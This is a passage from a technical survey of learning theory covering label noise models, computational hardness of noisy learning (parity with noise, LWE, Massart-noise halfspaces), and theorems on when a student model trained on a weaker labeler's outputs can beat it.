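The two-concept proof requires only that a rival concept explain the labels as well as the target does. This can easily happen even when the labeler isn't trying to mislead the student. Suppose the labeler learned its cutoff at a hospital whose machine reads 0.1 too high, so it learned 0.6. If it now labels readings from a correctly adjusted machine, it makes the errors in the first row of the table.

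*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a similar example for numerical predictions, measuring error by mean squared error. Each input has three independent features, u, z and v, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The labeler predicts 2u + z + v. The student can use only u and z, so it learns 2u + z from the labels. The target is either u/2 + v or −(u/2 + v).

| Target | Labeler's error | Student's error |
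|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −(u/2 + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the labels and the student are identical in both cases, but the student is worse than its labeler in the first and better in the second. Li and Cai prove that any procedure without access to correct labels will, for one of the two targets, misjudge which case it is in at least half the time. So nobody can tell from the labeler's labels alone whether the student has beaten its labeler.

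A few correct labels can change this. If the cutoff is known to be either 0.5 or 0.7, one correct label for a reading between them is enough to tell which it is. Li and Cai show that a student deciding how much weight to give each of m labelers has at most m − 1 unknown quantities to determine, however complex the student is.

A better objection to the limit is that the worst cases may be rare. For example, parity functions on 20 attributes have about a million possible inputs. If the labeler permanently mislabels a random 40% of them, the target disagrees with 40% of the labels, while every other parity function almost certainly disagrees with between 49.7% and 50.3%. The student can therefore recover the target, even though the labeler's error rate is far above the 25% at which the worst-case guarantee ends.

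Coding theory has similar results. *Two Theorems in List Decoding* (2010) considers codes with a large alphabet, which corresponds to many possible labels. An adversary chooses which symbols to corrupt, but their new values are random. For nearly all error patterns, the correct message is still the only one that fits, even with up to about twice as many errors as a worst-case guarantee allows.

An error pattern that is rare among all possible patterns, however, can still be common among trained labelers. If we divide the medical readings into 1,000 equal intervals and mislabel 100 of them at random, the probability that the mislabeled intervals are exactly the 100 between 0.5 and 0.6 is about one in 6 × 10¹³⁹. The labeler from the hospital with the faulty machine produces that pattern every time. A trained model's errors come from a rule it learned, so they are likely to follow a pattern,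 and a student trained on its labels may learn the same pattern. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an experimental study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels, identifies imitation of the labeler's mistakes as one of two phenomena to understand.

A student can inherit very different amounts of error from equally accurate labelers. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the labelers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases. The student's error is 3 when the student cannot represent the larger part of the labelers' error, and 6 when it can.

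## Limits on what efficient algorithms can do

Most of the guarantees so far assume the student can search its whole concept class for the concept that disagrees with the fewest labels, which is infeasible for classes as large as the parity functions. An efficient student needs a faster method, but some methods that work on correct labels fail when a few labels are wrong, even though the labels still determine the target concept.

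### Parity with random errors

Parity functions are easy to learn from correct labels because each example is a linear equation. If an input has only attributes 1, 4 and 7 present and its label is positive, then an odd number of those three attributes belong to the target's subset. With 1,000 attributes there are 1,000 yes-or-no unknowns, and slightly more than 1,000 random examples determine them all. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, finds the solution in about a billion steps.

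If each label flips with probability 10%, about 5,100 labels still determine the target with 95% probability, by the direct comparison used earlier for random noise. Elimination no longer finds it, because adding equations also combines their errors. The sum of two equations is wrong if exactly one of their labels is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The sum of four is wrong 30% of the time, and the sum of 20 is wrong 49.4% of the time, almost as often as a random guess. The student could instead keep picking sets of 1,000 examples until all the labels in a set are correct, but this would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts.

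Cryptographers call this problem *learning parity with noise*. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines it as finding hidden yes-or-no variables from linear equations that are each true with a fixed probability between one half and 1. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, and a proof would imply that P ≠ NP, so theorists assume that it is. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) still proves a theorem by assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem with constant probability.

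The assumption also underlies some public-key encryption and hashing schemes. *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (2025) describes an attack for very low noise rates, of order (log n)²/n for n unknowns. The attack needs a long computation on the inputs before the labels arrive. It does not threaten the assumption at a constant noise rate such as 10%.

Kearns's statistical queries do not help with learning parity functions either, because a typical query has almost the same answer whichever one is the target. A labeler with random errors can therefore be right 90% of the time while no known efficient student does noticeably better than guessing, although a student with unlimited computing time would make no errors.

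### Boosting stops at the noise rate

*Boosting* is a general method for turning a weak learner into a strong one. The weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, with an error of at most 49%, say, but it must do so on every input distribution. The booster runs it many times on reweighted versions of the data and combines the resulting hypotheses. With correct labels, this can bring the error as close to zero as desired. Kalai and Servedio (2005) explain in *Boosting in the presence of noise* why random label errors interfere with boosting.

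Suppose 8% of inputs are truly positive. A weak learner can meet its accuracy requirement by always answering "negative," which has an error of 8% but gives the booster no useful information. With correct labels, the booster gives the positive examples more weight until they make up half the weighted data, where "always negative" has an error of 50% and no longer meets the requirement.

This reweighting fails with 10% random noise. Among 1,000 examples, 80 are truly positive, and 72 of those keep a positive label. Of the 920 negative examples, 92 are mislabeled as positive. Only 72 of the 164 examples labeled positive, or 44%, are therefore truly positive. Even if the booster sends the weak learner only examples labeled positive, most of them are truly negative, and "always negative" still does better than guessing.

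To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Servedio had to close two loopholes.

- The booster might learn the target without any help from the weak learner. They therefore use *pseudorandom* targets, functions that are quick to compute but that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. Such functions exist if *one-way functions* do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.
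- The booster might repeat a few examples many times in the hope that some are positive. The weak learner answers this by memorizing the majority label of every example that it sees often and calling everything else negative. It reveals the target only if nearly half of its sample consists of distinct, truly positive examples.

Kalai and Servedio show that if one-way functions exist, no efficient booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can guarantee a true error below the noise rate η by any fixed amount. They also give a booster whose error gets within any ε of η. Under random noise, η is the labeler's error rate, so boosting can make a student about as accurate as its labeler, but there is no general guarantee that the student will be more accurate.

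This limit applies to boosters that must work with every weak learner. If the weak learner's hypotheses must also have covariance with the target above some fixed positive amount, "always negative" no longer qualifies, and Kalai and Servedio prove that their booster can then reach any accuracy. The limit also doesn't apply to algorithms designed for one concept class, which can use the structure of that class.

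### An efficient algorithm for Massart noise

The best-studied class of this kind is *halfspaces*, also called linear separators. A halfspace multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and labels the input positive if the total reaches a threshold. A cutoff on a line is the one-dimensional case. Linear programming finds a good halfspace efficiently when the labels are correct, and efficient algorithms for random classification noise have existed since the 1990s.

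Massart noise was much harder to handle than random noise. In 1988, Sloan asked for an efficient algorithm that learns disjunctions, a special case of halfspaces, under Massart noise. Three decades later, nobody had one that was guaranteed to disagree with at most 49% of the labels, even if each label flipped with probability at most 1%. The correction formula for statistical queries does not work here because it needs a single known flip rate, and under Massart noise the rate varies from input to input in an unknown way.

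*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm. The simplest version assumes that the correct boundary passes through the origin, that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, and that none lies within distance γ of the boundary. This γ is the *margin* of the halfspace, which is different from the margin 1 − 2η of the labels.

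1. Choose a number λ slightly above η. To score a candidate halfspace, take each example's distance r from the candidate's boundary. Charge (1 − λ)r if the candidate disagrees with the label, and credit λr if it agrees.
2. Find a candidate whose average charge is negative. Because the charge is a convex function of the weights, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each example, finds one quickly.
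3. Find a distance T such that the candidate disagrees with at most about an η fraction of the labels on inputs further than T from its boundary.
4. Let the candidate label all those inputs for good, remove them, and start again on the rest. Stop when less than an ε fraction of inputs remains.

The result is a list of halfspaces, each with its own distance T. A new input gets its label from the first halfspace on the list whose boundary is at least T away from it.

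The expected charge at a single input is

(candidate's disagreement rate at that input − λ) × r.

At every input, the target disagrees with the label with probability at most η. Because η is below λ, the target's charge is negative everywhere, so Step 2 always has a solution. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this is the only place where their proof uses the Massart condition.

Step 3 also always succeeds. If T is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an input at distance r is included in the set of inputs at distance T or more with probability r. The expected sum of (disagreement rate − λ) over that set therefore equals the average charge, which is negative. So at least one T gives a negative sum, and the disagreement rate among inputs at that distance or more is below λ.

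For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and a candidate halfspace disagrees with 5% of the labels on the 30% of inputs at distance 0.8 from its boundary, and with 25% on the rest, at distance 0.1. Its average loss is 0.3 × (−0.05) × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.1 = −0.0015. This is negative because distant inputs count for more, although the candidate disagrees with 19% of the labels overall, which is more than λ. The algorithm keeps the candidate's answers on the distant 30% and looks for a new halfspace for the other 70%.

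Under Massart noise, the student must train in repeated rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that minimizing any convex loss once over all the data cannot guarantee a result even slightly better than guessing. When there is no margin, their algorithm removes outliers and rescales the data before each round, and still runs in polynomial time.

### Why the guarantee may not beat the labeler

The 2019 algorithm guarantees that the student disagrees with the labeler on at most an η + ε fraction of examples. The resulting bound on the student's true error depends on how often the labeler is actually wrong.

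If each label flips with probability 10%, the lowest possible rate of disagreement with the labels is also 10%. A student whose disagreement rate is within ε of that has a true error of at most ε/0.8, so it can get as close to the target as desired by making ε small enough.

Now suppose that labels flip with probability 10% on only 2% of inputs and are always right elsewhere. The labeler's error is 0.2%, fifty times lower than before, but η is still 0.1, so the algorithm still guarantees only that the student disagrees with the labels at a rate of at most 10% + ε. Ignoring ε, the student's true error can be as high as 10.2%, the sum of its disagreement with the labels and the labeler's own error. A student that is wrong on all the noisy inputs, and on clean inputs that make up another 8.2% of the total, would meet the guarantee and still be wrong about 50 times as often as its labeler.

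So making most of the labels more reliable improves the labeler without improving the guarantee. The algorithm compares the student with the worst flip rate that the noise allows, and cannot detect where the labels are better. The margin version gains slightly if the average flip rate is well below η. The gain in this example is about 0.0006 percentage points with a margin of 0.1, using the constants in the proof.

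### What the lower bounds rule out

The 2019 algorithm is close to the best possible. Chen and colleagues first proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can always match the label disagreement of the best halfspace, but their result did not rule out an algorithm that comes within a factor of two of it. Diakonikolas and Kane ruled this out by proving that any efficient statistical query algorithm must in some cases have a label disagreement of at least a constant fraction of η. This holds even if the labeler's average error is far smaller than η and tends to zero as the number of attributes grows.

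Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the bound to η, which matches the algorithm's guarantee. Their theorem holds even if every flip probability is either zero or η and nearly all are zero, as in the 0.2% example. If the labeler's average error is a and the student disagrees with at least a fraction η of the labels, the student's true error is at least η − a. With η = 0.1 and a = 0.002, that is 9.8%, so with enough attributes there are cases in which every efficient student of this kind is far worse than its labeler.

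In the proof, the inputs are lists of numbers that follow a bell curve, and 90% of the labels are positive if η is 0.1. Positive and negative examples differ only in how they are distributed along one secret direction. Even along that direction, the averages of the coordinate, its square, its cube and so on up to a high power are nearly the same for both. Queries of ordinary accuracy therefore can't distinguish the labels from independent draws that are positive 90% of the time, and a student limited to such queries can do no better than call everything positive.

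The examples form separate positive and negative intervals along the secret direction, plus a few intervals where labels flip 10% of the time. A polynomial can be positive on some intervals and negative on others, and it becomes a halfspace when the student treats each of its terms as an attribute. For example, a circle is a halfspace for a student that receives x² and y² as well as x and y.

Nasser and Tiegel's theorem also covers η = 1/2. Even if the labeler guesses at random on only a vanishing fraction of inputs and is right on all the others, no efficient statistical query algorithm can always beat random guessing. The same holds under Tsybakov's condition for a wide range of its parameters, although a modest number of examples would be enough to learn with unlimited computing time.

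The problem becomes easy again when the labeler's average error is at most about (log d)/d for d attributes, because a large enough part of the sample is then likely to be free of errors, as Nasser and Tiegel note. With ten attributes, roughly 5,000 correct labels determine the halfspace well enough to compete with a labeler that is wrong 0.2% of the time. About one in 22,000 samples of that size contains no errors, so a student with plenty of data can fit many samples and keep the hypothesis that does best on fresh labels. With 1,000 attributes and the same error rate, the student needs about 500,000 correct labels, and only one in 5 × 10⁴³⁴ samples of that size contains no errors.

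Lower bounds for statistical queries need no unproved assumption, but they don't apply to all algorithms. The main known exception is Gaussian elimination, which makes parity easy to learn when labels are correct. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers all polynomial-time algorithms by assuming that another problem, *learning with errors* (LWE), is hard.

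LWE resembles noisy parity, but the arithmetic is modulo a larger number q, and each answer is off by a small random amount instead of being occasionally flipped. The task is to tell such answers from random numbers. The proof converts LWE data into labeled examples by keeping only the samples that meet certain conditions. The labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise if the data has a hidden solution, and are almost independent of the inputs if the data is random. A good enough learner could therefore be used to solve LWE, since low label disagreement on these examples would mean there is a hidden solution.

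In the conversion, the small errors in LWE produce inputs where both labels are equally likely. Massart noise does not allow this, so Diakonikolas and colleagues cut out the intervals where it happens.

| Result | Label disagreement that efficient students cannot guarantee | Algorithms covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | nearly that of the best halfspace | statistical queries | none |
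| Diakonikolas and Kane | below a constant fraction of η | statistical queries | none |
| Nasser and Tiegel | below η | statistical queries | none |
| The 2022 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues | below a constant fraction of η | all polynomial-time algorithms | LWE is hard |

These results hold whatever form the student's hypothesis takes, so they apply both to a student that returns a large neural network and to one that returns a halfspace.

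### The assumptions in late 2026

The cryptographic theorem assumes that solving LWE with n unknowns takes longer than 2^(n^c) steps for every c below 1. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that solves two versions of LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in *quasi-polynomial* time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than the theorem assumes is possible for LWE. Both versions have extra algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient.

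The theorem uses plain LWE, which lacks that structure, and its assumption still stands. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no faster attack on plain LWE, even with a quantum computer, and none on the structured version with an ordinary computer. CIRG adds that other results in the same collection strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured systems.

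Kalai and Servedio's theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. They exist if either noisy parity or plain LWE is hard, so the theorem would still apply if only one of these problems turned out to be easy.

### Halfspaces and fixed errors

The worst case for an efficient student is worse still if the labeler always makes the same errors on the same examples. Agnostic noise covers such errors, and Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that under it, no efficient statistical query algorithm for halfspaces can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the labeler's error tends to zero as the number of attributes grows. He extended this to all efficient algorithms under an assumption about random logical formulas.

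The next table compares the guarantees possible for students learning halfspaces with no assumptions about the input distribution. It omits small ε terms. As before, a is the labeler's average error.

| Labeler's errors | True error with unlimited computing | True error in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Random at the same rate everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Massart noise | 0 | between η − a and η + a |
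| Fixed, in the worst places | about a | close to 50% |

The lower end of the Massart range applies to statistical query algorithms. In the last row, the student could match its labeler with unlimited computing time, but in polynomial time it may learn almost nothing.

These bounds concern the worst input distribution and the worst placement of errors. The hard cases rely on a secret direction and carefully matched averages, which there is little reason to expect in medical readings or photographs. The bounds explain why no theorem can guarantee more without assumptions about the inputs, but they do not predict how well an ordinary student will do.

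Uneven errors can still harm predictions on ordinary data. Chen and colleagues varied the label flip rates across demographic groups in a standard census data set. With some off-the-shelf algorithms, adding noise to labels outside a group could make predictions for that group much worse. Their own algorithm, designed for Massart noise, avoided this without losing overall accuracy.

### Inputs with a known structure

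Efficient students can do much better if the inputs follow a *Gaussian* distribution, which is a bell curve in every direction. If the correct boundary also passes through the center, a polynomial-time algorithm gets within ε of the lowest possible label disagreement under Massart noise, so its true error can be made as small as desired. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the best algorithm takes about d^(log(1/ε)) steps for d attributes, up to a constant in the exponent, so each halving of ε multiplies the running time by a fixed power of d. A matching lower bound holds for statistical query algorithms.

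Gaussian inputs also help with fixed errors. Diakonikolas and Kane mention efficient algorithms that keep the label disagreement within a constant factor of the lowest possible. This is far better than 50% disagreement, but it does not guarantee that the student beats its labeler.

A student that relies on such an assumption gets no guarantee if the assumption is false. In *testable learning*, the algorithm first checks the data, then either rejects it or returns a hypothesis with a certificate that it disagrees with the labels at most ε more often than the best halfspace does. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, gave the first such algorithm for halfspaces with boundaries in any position. Its running time is quasi-polynomial too.

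Their algorithm first learns a candidate halfspace and cuts the input space into thin stripes parallel to its boundary. It then checks that

- each stripe contains the share of inputs that a Gaussian distribution predicts;
- the averages of low powers of the attributes within each stripe are close to their Gaussian values;
- the labels in each stripe favor the candidate by a margin of about 1 − 2η, however the student weights the inputs with the square of a low-degree polynomial.

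If another halfspace fitted the labels better, the labels would match it on most of the inputs where the two halfspaces differ. Polynomials can approximate that region, so the third check would fail.

The certificate covers only disagreement with the given labels. If a labeler always applies the same wrong halfspace to Gaussian inputs, its labels satisfy the Massart condition with η = 0, so the algorithm must accept the data and certify a copy of the labeler.

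### Halfspaces with a margin

If every input lies at least a margin γ from the correct boundary, efficient students need much less data. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) and independent work by Diakonikolas and Zarifis both give efficient algorithms that need about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, the same as the best known figure for efficient algorithms under random noise. The last column of the table uses γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 and ignores constants and logarithms.

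| Method | Label disagreement | Examples needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 algorithm | η + ε | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10 trillion |
| Chen and colleagues | η + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues; Diakonikolas and Zarifis | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |
| Unlimited computing time | labeler's average error + ε | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |

Earlier algorithms wasted data by repeatedly narrowing to small regions and discarding the examples outside them. The two new algorithms use every example but give more weight to those near the current boundary. This weighting nearly cancels the distance r that made far-away inputs dominate the 2019 score. Both algorithms also return a single halfspace instead of a list. There is evidence that efficient algorithms cannot reduce 1/ε² to 1/ε, even under random noise.

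The margin results reduce the data needed but don't improve the accuracy guarantee, which is still η + ε. The update rule of Chandrasekaran and colleagues helps to explain why. The algorithm adjusts the weights toward the label by an amount proportional to 2 − 2η when the current halfspace disagrees with it, and reinforces the current answer by an amount proportional to 2η when they agree. With η = 0.1, the two amounts are 1.8 and 0.2. If the halfspace disagrees with 10% of the labels on some kind of input, the adjustments cancel, because 0.1 × 1.8 equals 0.9 × 0.2. That is the right place to stop if 10% of those labels are wrong, but if they are all correct, stopping there leaves the student with a 10% error on those inputs.

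A student can achieve error below η with the help of another classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that, given Massart-noisy labels and the ability to query any classifier, an efficient student can find a halfspace that disagrees with the labels at most ε more often than that classifier does. The student can therefore turn a complicated model that is close to the best possible into a halfspace that is about as good, but finding such a model in the first place is hard.

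### Malicious and nasty noise in polynomial time

Blanc and colleagues asked how much harder nasty noise is than malicious noise for efficient students. The answer depends on whether the student must succeed on every input distribution or only on one.

Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for students that must succeed on every distribution. The conversion mentioned earlier, from an error of τ under malicious noise to about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, keeps the student efficient. At η = 0.1, an error of 11.1% becomes at most 20.2%, so a student at the deterministic limit for malicious noise ends up close to the deterministic limit for nasty noise.

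The nasty adversary has the extra power to remove examples it chooses. Suppose it removes every reading between 0.5 and 0.6. The remaining sample looks like data from a hospital where such readings never occur. A student that can learn under any distribution can learn under this one, and the removed readings add at most about η to its error. The nasty adversary also sees the sample in advance, but Blanc and Valiant's equivalence result rules out most of that advantage.

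The usual way to make a learning algorithm more reliable is to run it on several parts of the data and test the resulting hypotheses on another part. Blanc and colleagues show that this method can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can coordinate its corruptions across all the parts. They also found a replacement that works with modestly more data and time.

Kearns and Li showed that any efficient algorithm that learns from m correct examples can be adapted to tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. The equivalence extends this result to nasty noise, for which the obvious argument gave only rates well below 1/m.

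For a single known distribution, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that an efficient student can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. If one-way functions exist, then for any factor r there is a concept class that an efficient student can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient student can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The inputs are uniformly distributed and divided into two groups. The labels in the first group are the bits of a codeword, each repeated on many inputs. The labels in the second group come from a pseudorandom function whose secret key depends on the codeword. A student that recovers the codeword can predict every label, but without it an efficient student can only guess the labels in the second group.

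Suppose 2% of the bits in every codeword are ones and the rest are zeros. A nasty adversary can change those ones to zeros, which makes all codewords look the same. A malicious adversary cannot remove the correct labels, so it can only add wrong labels beside them. The student then sees both labels for the same bit and knows the adversary has tampered with it. Even if the adversary makes 10% of the bits unreadable in this way, a suitable error-correcting code narrows the codeword down to a short list, and the student uses the second group of inputs to pick the right codeword.

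This does not contradict the equivalence, because the student relies on seeing every bit. On a distribution where the inputs that carry the ones never occur, the student would fail even with correct labels, so the class is not efficiently learnable on every distribution.

The malicious learner in this construction gains information from contradictory labels. Many other algorithms are unaffected when the same input is added twice, once with each label. For students of this kind, Blanc and colleagues prove that the gap is at most a factor of about two. A malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using one corruption to cancel a correct example and another to insert a false one. So if an efficient student of this kind tolerates 10% malicious noise, some efficient student tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 5%. Blanc and colleagues also prove that the factor of two is necessary if one-way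 functions exist. Their class with the larger gap is artificial, and they leave open whether using contradictory labels helps a student in any natural class.

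## Theorems in which a weaker model supplies the labels

A student cannot determine from a fixed labeler's answers which of two equally well-fitting concepts is the target. To guarantee that the student beats such a labeler, a theorem needs an assumption that distinguishes the two. Several theorems since 2024 do this without random label flips, by assuming that the student's way of learning suits the target better than it suits the labeler's errors.

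### Mislabeled inputs with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang and colleagues assume that inputs have neighbors. For example, a movie review and its paraphrase might be neighbors. A *robust* student gives neighbors the same label. If the labeler is wrong about a review but right about its paraphrases, a robust student that copies the wrong label will contradict the correct ones.

Suppose the labeler mislabels a fraction α of the inputs whose correct label is positive, with α below one half. *Expansion* with constant c means that if a sufficiently large set makes up a fraction p of the correctly labeled positive inputs, its neighbors make up more than a fraction cp of the mislabeled ones. This condition has to hold only for sets on which some student in the class is both right and robust. Inputs whose correct label is negative have their own α and c.

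The bound follows from a short calculation if the student is robust everywhere. Let g be the fraction of well-labeled inputs that the student gets wrong, and b the fraction of mislabeled inputs that it gets right. The student is right on a fraction 1 − g of the well-labeled inputs, so it is also right on their neighbors, and b is at least c(1 − g). The student disagrees with the labels where it is wrong on well-labeled inputs or right on mislabeled ones:

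label disagreement = (1 − α)g + αb,

true error = (1 − α)g + α(1 − b).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the true error equals the label disagreement plus α(1 − 2b). Lang and colleagues require the label disagreement to be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. This keeps g at or below 1/4, so b is at least 3c/4, and

true error ≤ label disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the student is not robust on some inputs, the bound rises by 2α/(1 − 2α) times the fraction of such inputs. With c = 0, the bound reduces to the label disagreement plus the labeler's error, and it holds for any student.

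In the medical test, suppose that readings within 0.005 of each other are neighbors. A labeler with a cutoff of 0.6 mislabels all the positive readings between 0.5 and 0.6. Readings above 0.61 make up 97.5% of the well-labeled positive ones but have no mislabeled neighbors, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the labeler instead errs only when the third decimal is a 7, every mislabeled reading is surrounded by well-labeled ones, and c is close to 1 for students that learn a cutoff. Expansion therefore differs between these two labelers, even though they have the same error rate and their mistakes are equally fixed.

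Lang and colleagues measured c for the labeler that looks for "incredible" and "horrible," using movie reviews in which one of those words appeared more often than the other. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT. The true errors and label disagreements are the worst of five training runs.

| Correct label | Labeler's error | Expansion c | Student's label disagreement | Bound on true error | Student's true error |
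|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds in the table come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem, which we can reproduce from the two equations. For negative reviews, 0.89g + 0.11b = 0.12 and b is at least 0.848(1 − g), so b is at least 0.82. The student therefore corrects at least 82% of the labeler's mistakes, and its true error is at most 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.64), or about 5%. For positive reviews, the bound is above the labeler's error, and the student was indeed slightly worse than its labeler.

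These measurements required correct labels to identify the mislabeled reviews, and GPT-4 to rewrite those reviews so that they contained the right word. Checking expansion for every possible set is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained many students and used the lowest value of c they found, though the true value could be lower. The experiment supports the theorem's explanation for one task, but a user without correct labels cannot run the same check.

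Robustness on every neighbor is also a demanding assumption for a neural network. Lang and colleagues therefore prove the same bound under *average-case robustness*, which limits how often the student gives different labels to an input and a random neighbor. If this happens 1% of the time, then for at least 90% of inputs, the student gives at least 90% of the neighbors the same label as the input. The bound then requires expansion to hold even after a small share of the links between neighbors is removed, so that it does not depend on a few rare paraphrases.

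A second theorem covers inputs the labeler leaves unlabeled. If these inputs have enough neighbors among the labeled ones, a robust student extends the labels to them. On reviews that favored neither word, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. Blum and Mitchell's co-training guarantee is a special case of this theorem with c = 1.

### The gain equals the misfit under squared error

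For numerical predictions, a geometric argument replaces the neighbors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure error by mean squared error. They assume that the student's class contains the target and is *convex*, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. This holds, for example, if the student trains only the last linear layer of a network. The student returns the function in the class that is closest to the labels. Its remaining distance from the labels is the *misfit*, and the theorem states that

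student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit.

For the proof, let w be the labeler's function, s the student's and t the target. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between two functions and ⟨a, b⟩ for the average of their product. By convexity, the student could have moved a small fraction λ of the way from s to t. Its squared distance from the labels would then have been

‖w − s‖² − 2λ⟨w − s, t − s⟩ + λ²‖t − s‖².

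No such move can bring it closer to the labels, because s is already the closest function. For very small λ the last term is negligible, so ⟨w − s, t − s⟩ cannot be positive. Expanding the labeler's error gives

‖w − t‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² − 2⟨w − s, t − s⟩,

which is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

This is compatible with the two-concept proof, which allows no guaranteed gain, because the gain here is in squared error and not in how often the student is wrong. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.5 or 0.7, the labeler uses 0.6, and labels are 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The smallest convex class containing both possible targets also contains their averages, and the closest of these to the labels predicts 0.5 for every reading between 0.5 and 0.7. Its squared error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for either target, while the labeler's is 0.10. The reduction of 0.05 equals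 the misfit, as the theorem requires. But a student that uses this prediction as its probability of answering "positive" is still wrong on 10% of readings, as often as its labeler. The student lowers its squared error by predicting 0.5, even though it has learned nothing about which cutoff is correct.

The guaranteed gain also depends on the size of the class. If the class contained every cutoff, the student could fit the labels perfectly with a cutoff of 0.6, and both the misfit and the guaranteed gain would be zero. If the class only nearly contains the target, with a best possible error of ε, the bound loosens by a term of order √ε. An ε of 0.0001 adds about 0.01, up to a constant factor, which may exceed a small gain.

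Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove an upper limit on how much a student can improve on its labeler when both are classifiers that output probabilities. They measure loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The student's loss can be lower than the labeler's by at most a constant times the square root of the divergence between the labeler's predictions and the student's. Training minimizes that divergence, so a student trained to match its labeler closely can improve on it only slightly.

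### Errors that the student cannot represent

The misfit theorem needs a target that the student can represent. Li and Cai give an exact formula that does not. Consider a student that finds the closest function to the labels in a linear class. The labeler's error splits into a part inside that class and a part at right angles to it, and the student learns only the first part. Let A be the error that the student would have with correct labels. Then

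- labeler's error = representable part + unrepresentable part;
- student's error = A + representable part;
- gain = unrepresentable part − A.

When A is zero, the gain equals the misfit. The split also explains the earlier example, where labelers with an error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 or 6. The labeler's error is the sum of two components, 4 and 1, and A is 2. The student's error is 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller component, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the larger one.

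When A is positive, the misfit alone does not reveal the gain. In Li and Cai's two cases with identical labels, the student drops v, which it cannot use, from the labeler's 2u + z + v. The misfit is therefore 1 whether the target is u/2 + v or its negative. For any such student,

gain = misfit − 2 × average of (target × the part of the labels that the student dropped).

The average is 1 for the first target and −1 for the second, so the gain is −1 for the first and 3 for the second. The student discarded useful information in the first case, because the labeler was right about v, and discarded a mistake in the second, because the labeler had the sign of v wrong. If the student could represent the target, the average would be zero and the misfit alone would determine the gain.

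A second labeler does not help the student distinguish the two cases. Suppose it predicts −2u + z − v. If the first labeler has weight 5/8 and the second 3/8, the student predicts u/2 + z, with an error of 2 for the first target and 3 for the second. Swapping the weights swaps these errors, and equal weights give 2.25 in both cases. Li and Cai prove that no method of choosing the weights without correct labels can guarantee an expected error below 2.25, even with unlimited unlabeled data. With correct labels, the excess error over the best weighting falls in inverse proportion to the number of those labels.

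The formula changes for learning rules that shrink their output toward zero, because the labeler's errors can then cancel the student's own bias. Such a student can learn more accurately from wrong labels than from correct ones. For example, if the target is always 1 and the student learns to output half the label value, it outputs 0.5 after training on correct labels, with a squared error of 0.25, but outputs 1, with no error, after training on a labeler that always answers 2.

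### The square of the labeler's loss

The student's gain also comes from shrinkage in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The labeler and the student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. The labeler has few units and the best possible output weights for the correct labels. The student has far more units, starts from zero and trains on the labeler's outputs by gradient descent, stopping early. Squared loss is scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1.

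A wide student learns some patterns much faster than others. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the labeler's answer along a pattern with speed λ. Suppose the target uses only patterns with speed 1, and most of the labeler's error lies along patterns with speed 0.001. At t = 10, the student has learned 99.995% of the labeler's answer along the fast patterns and only 1% along the slow ones. At t = 10,000, it has also learned 99.995% along the slow ones and is nearly a copy of the labeler.

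Medvedev and colleagues assume that the target lies along the fast patterns, rather than making an assumption about noise. They prove that the labeler's error falls mostly along the slow patterns, because a small set of random units cannot produce the target without adding unrelated patterns.

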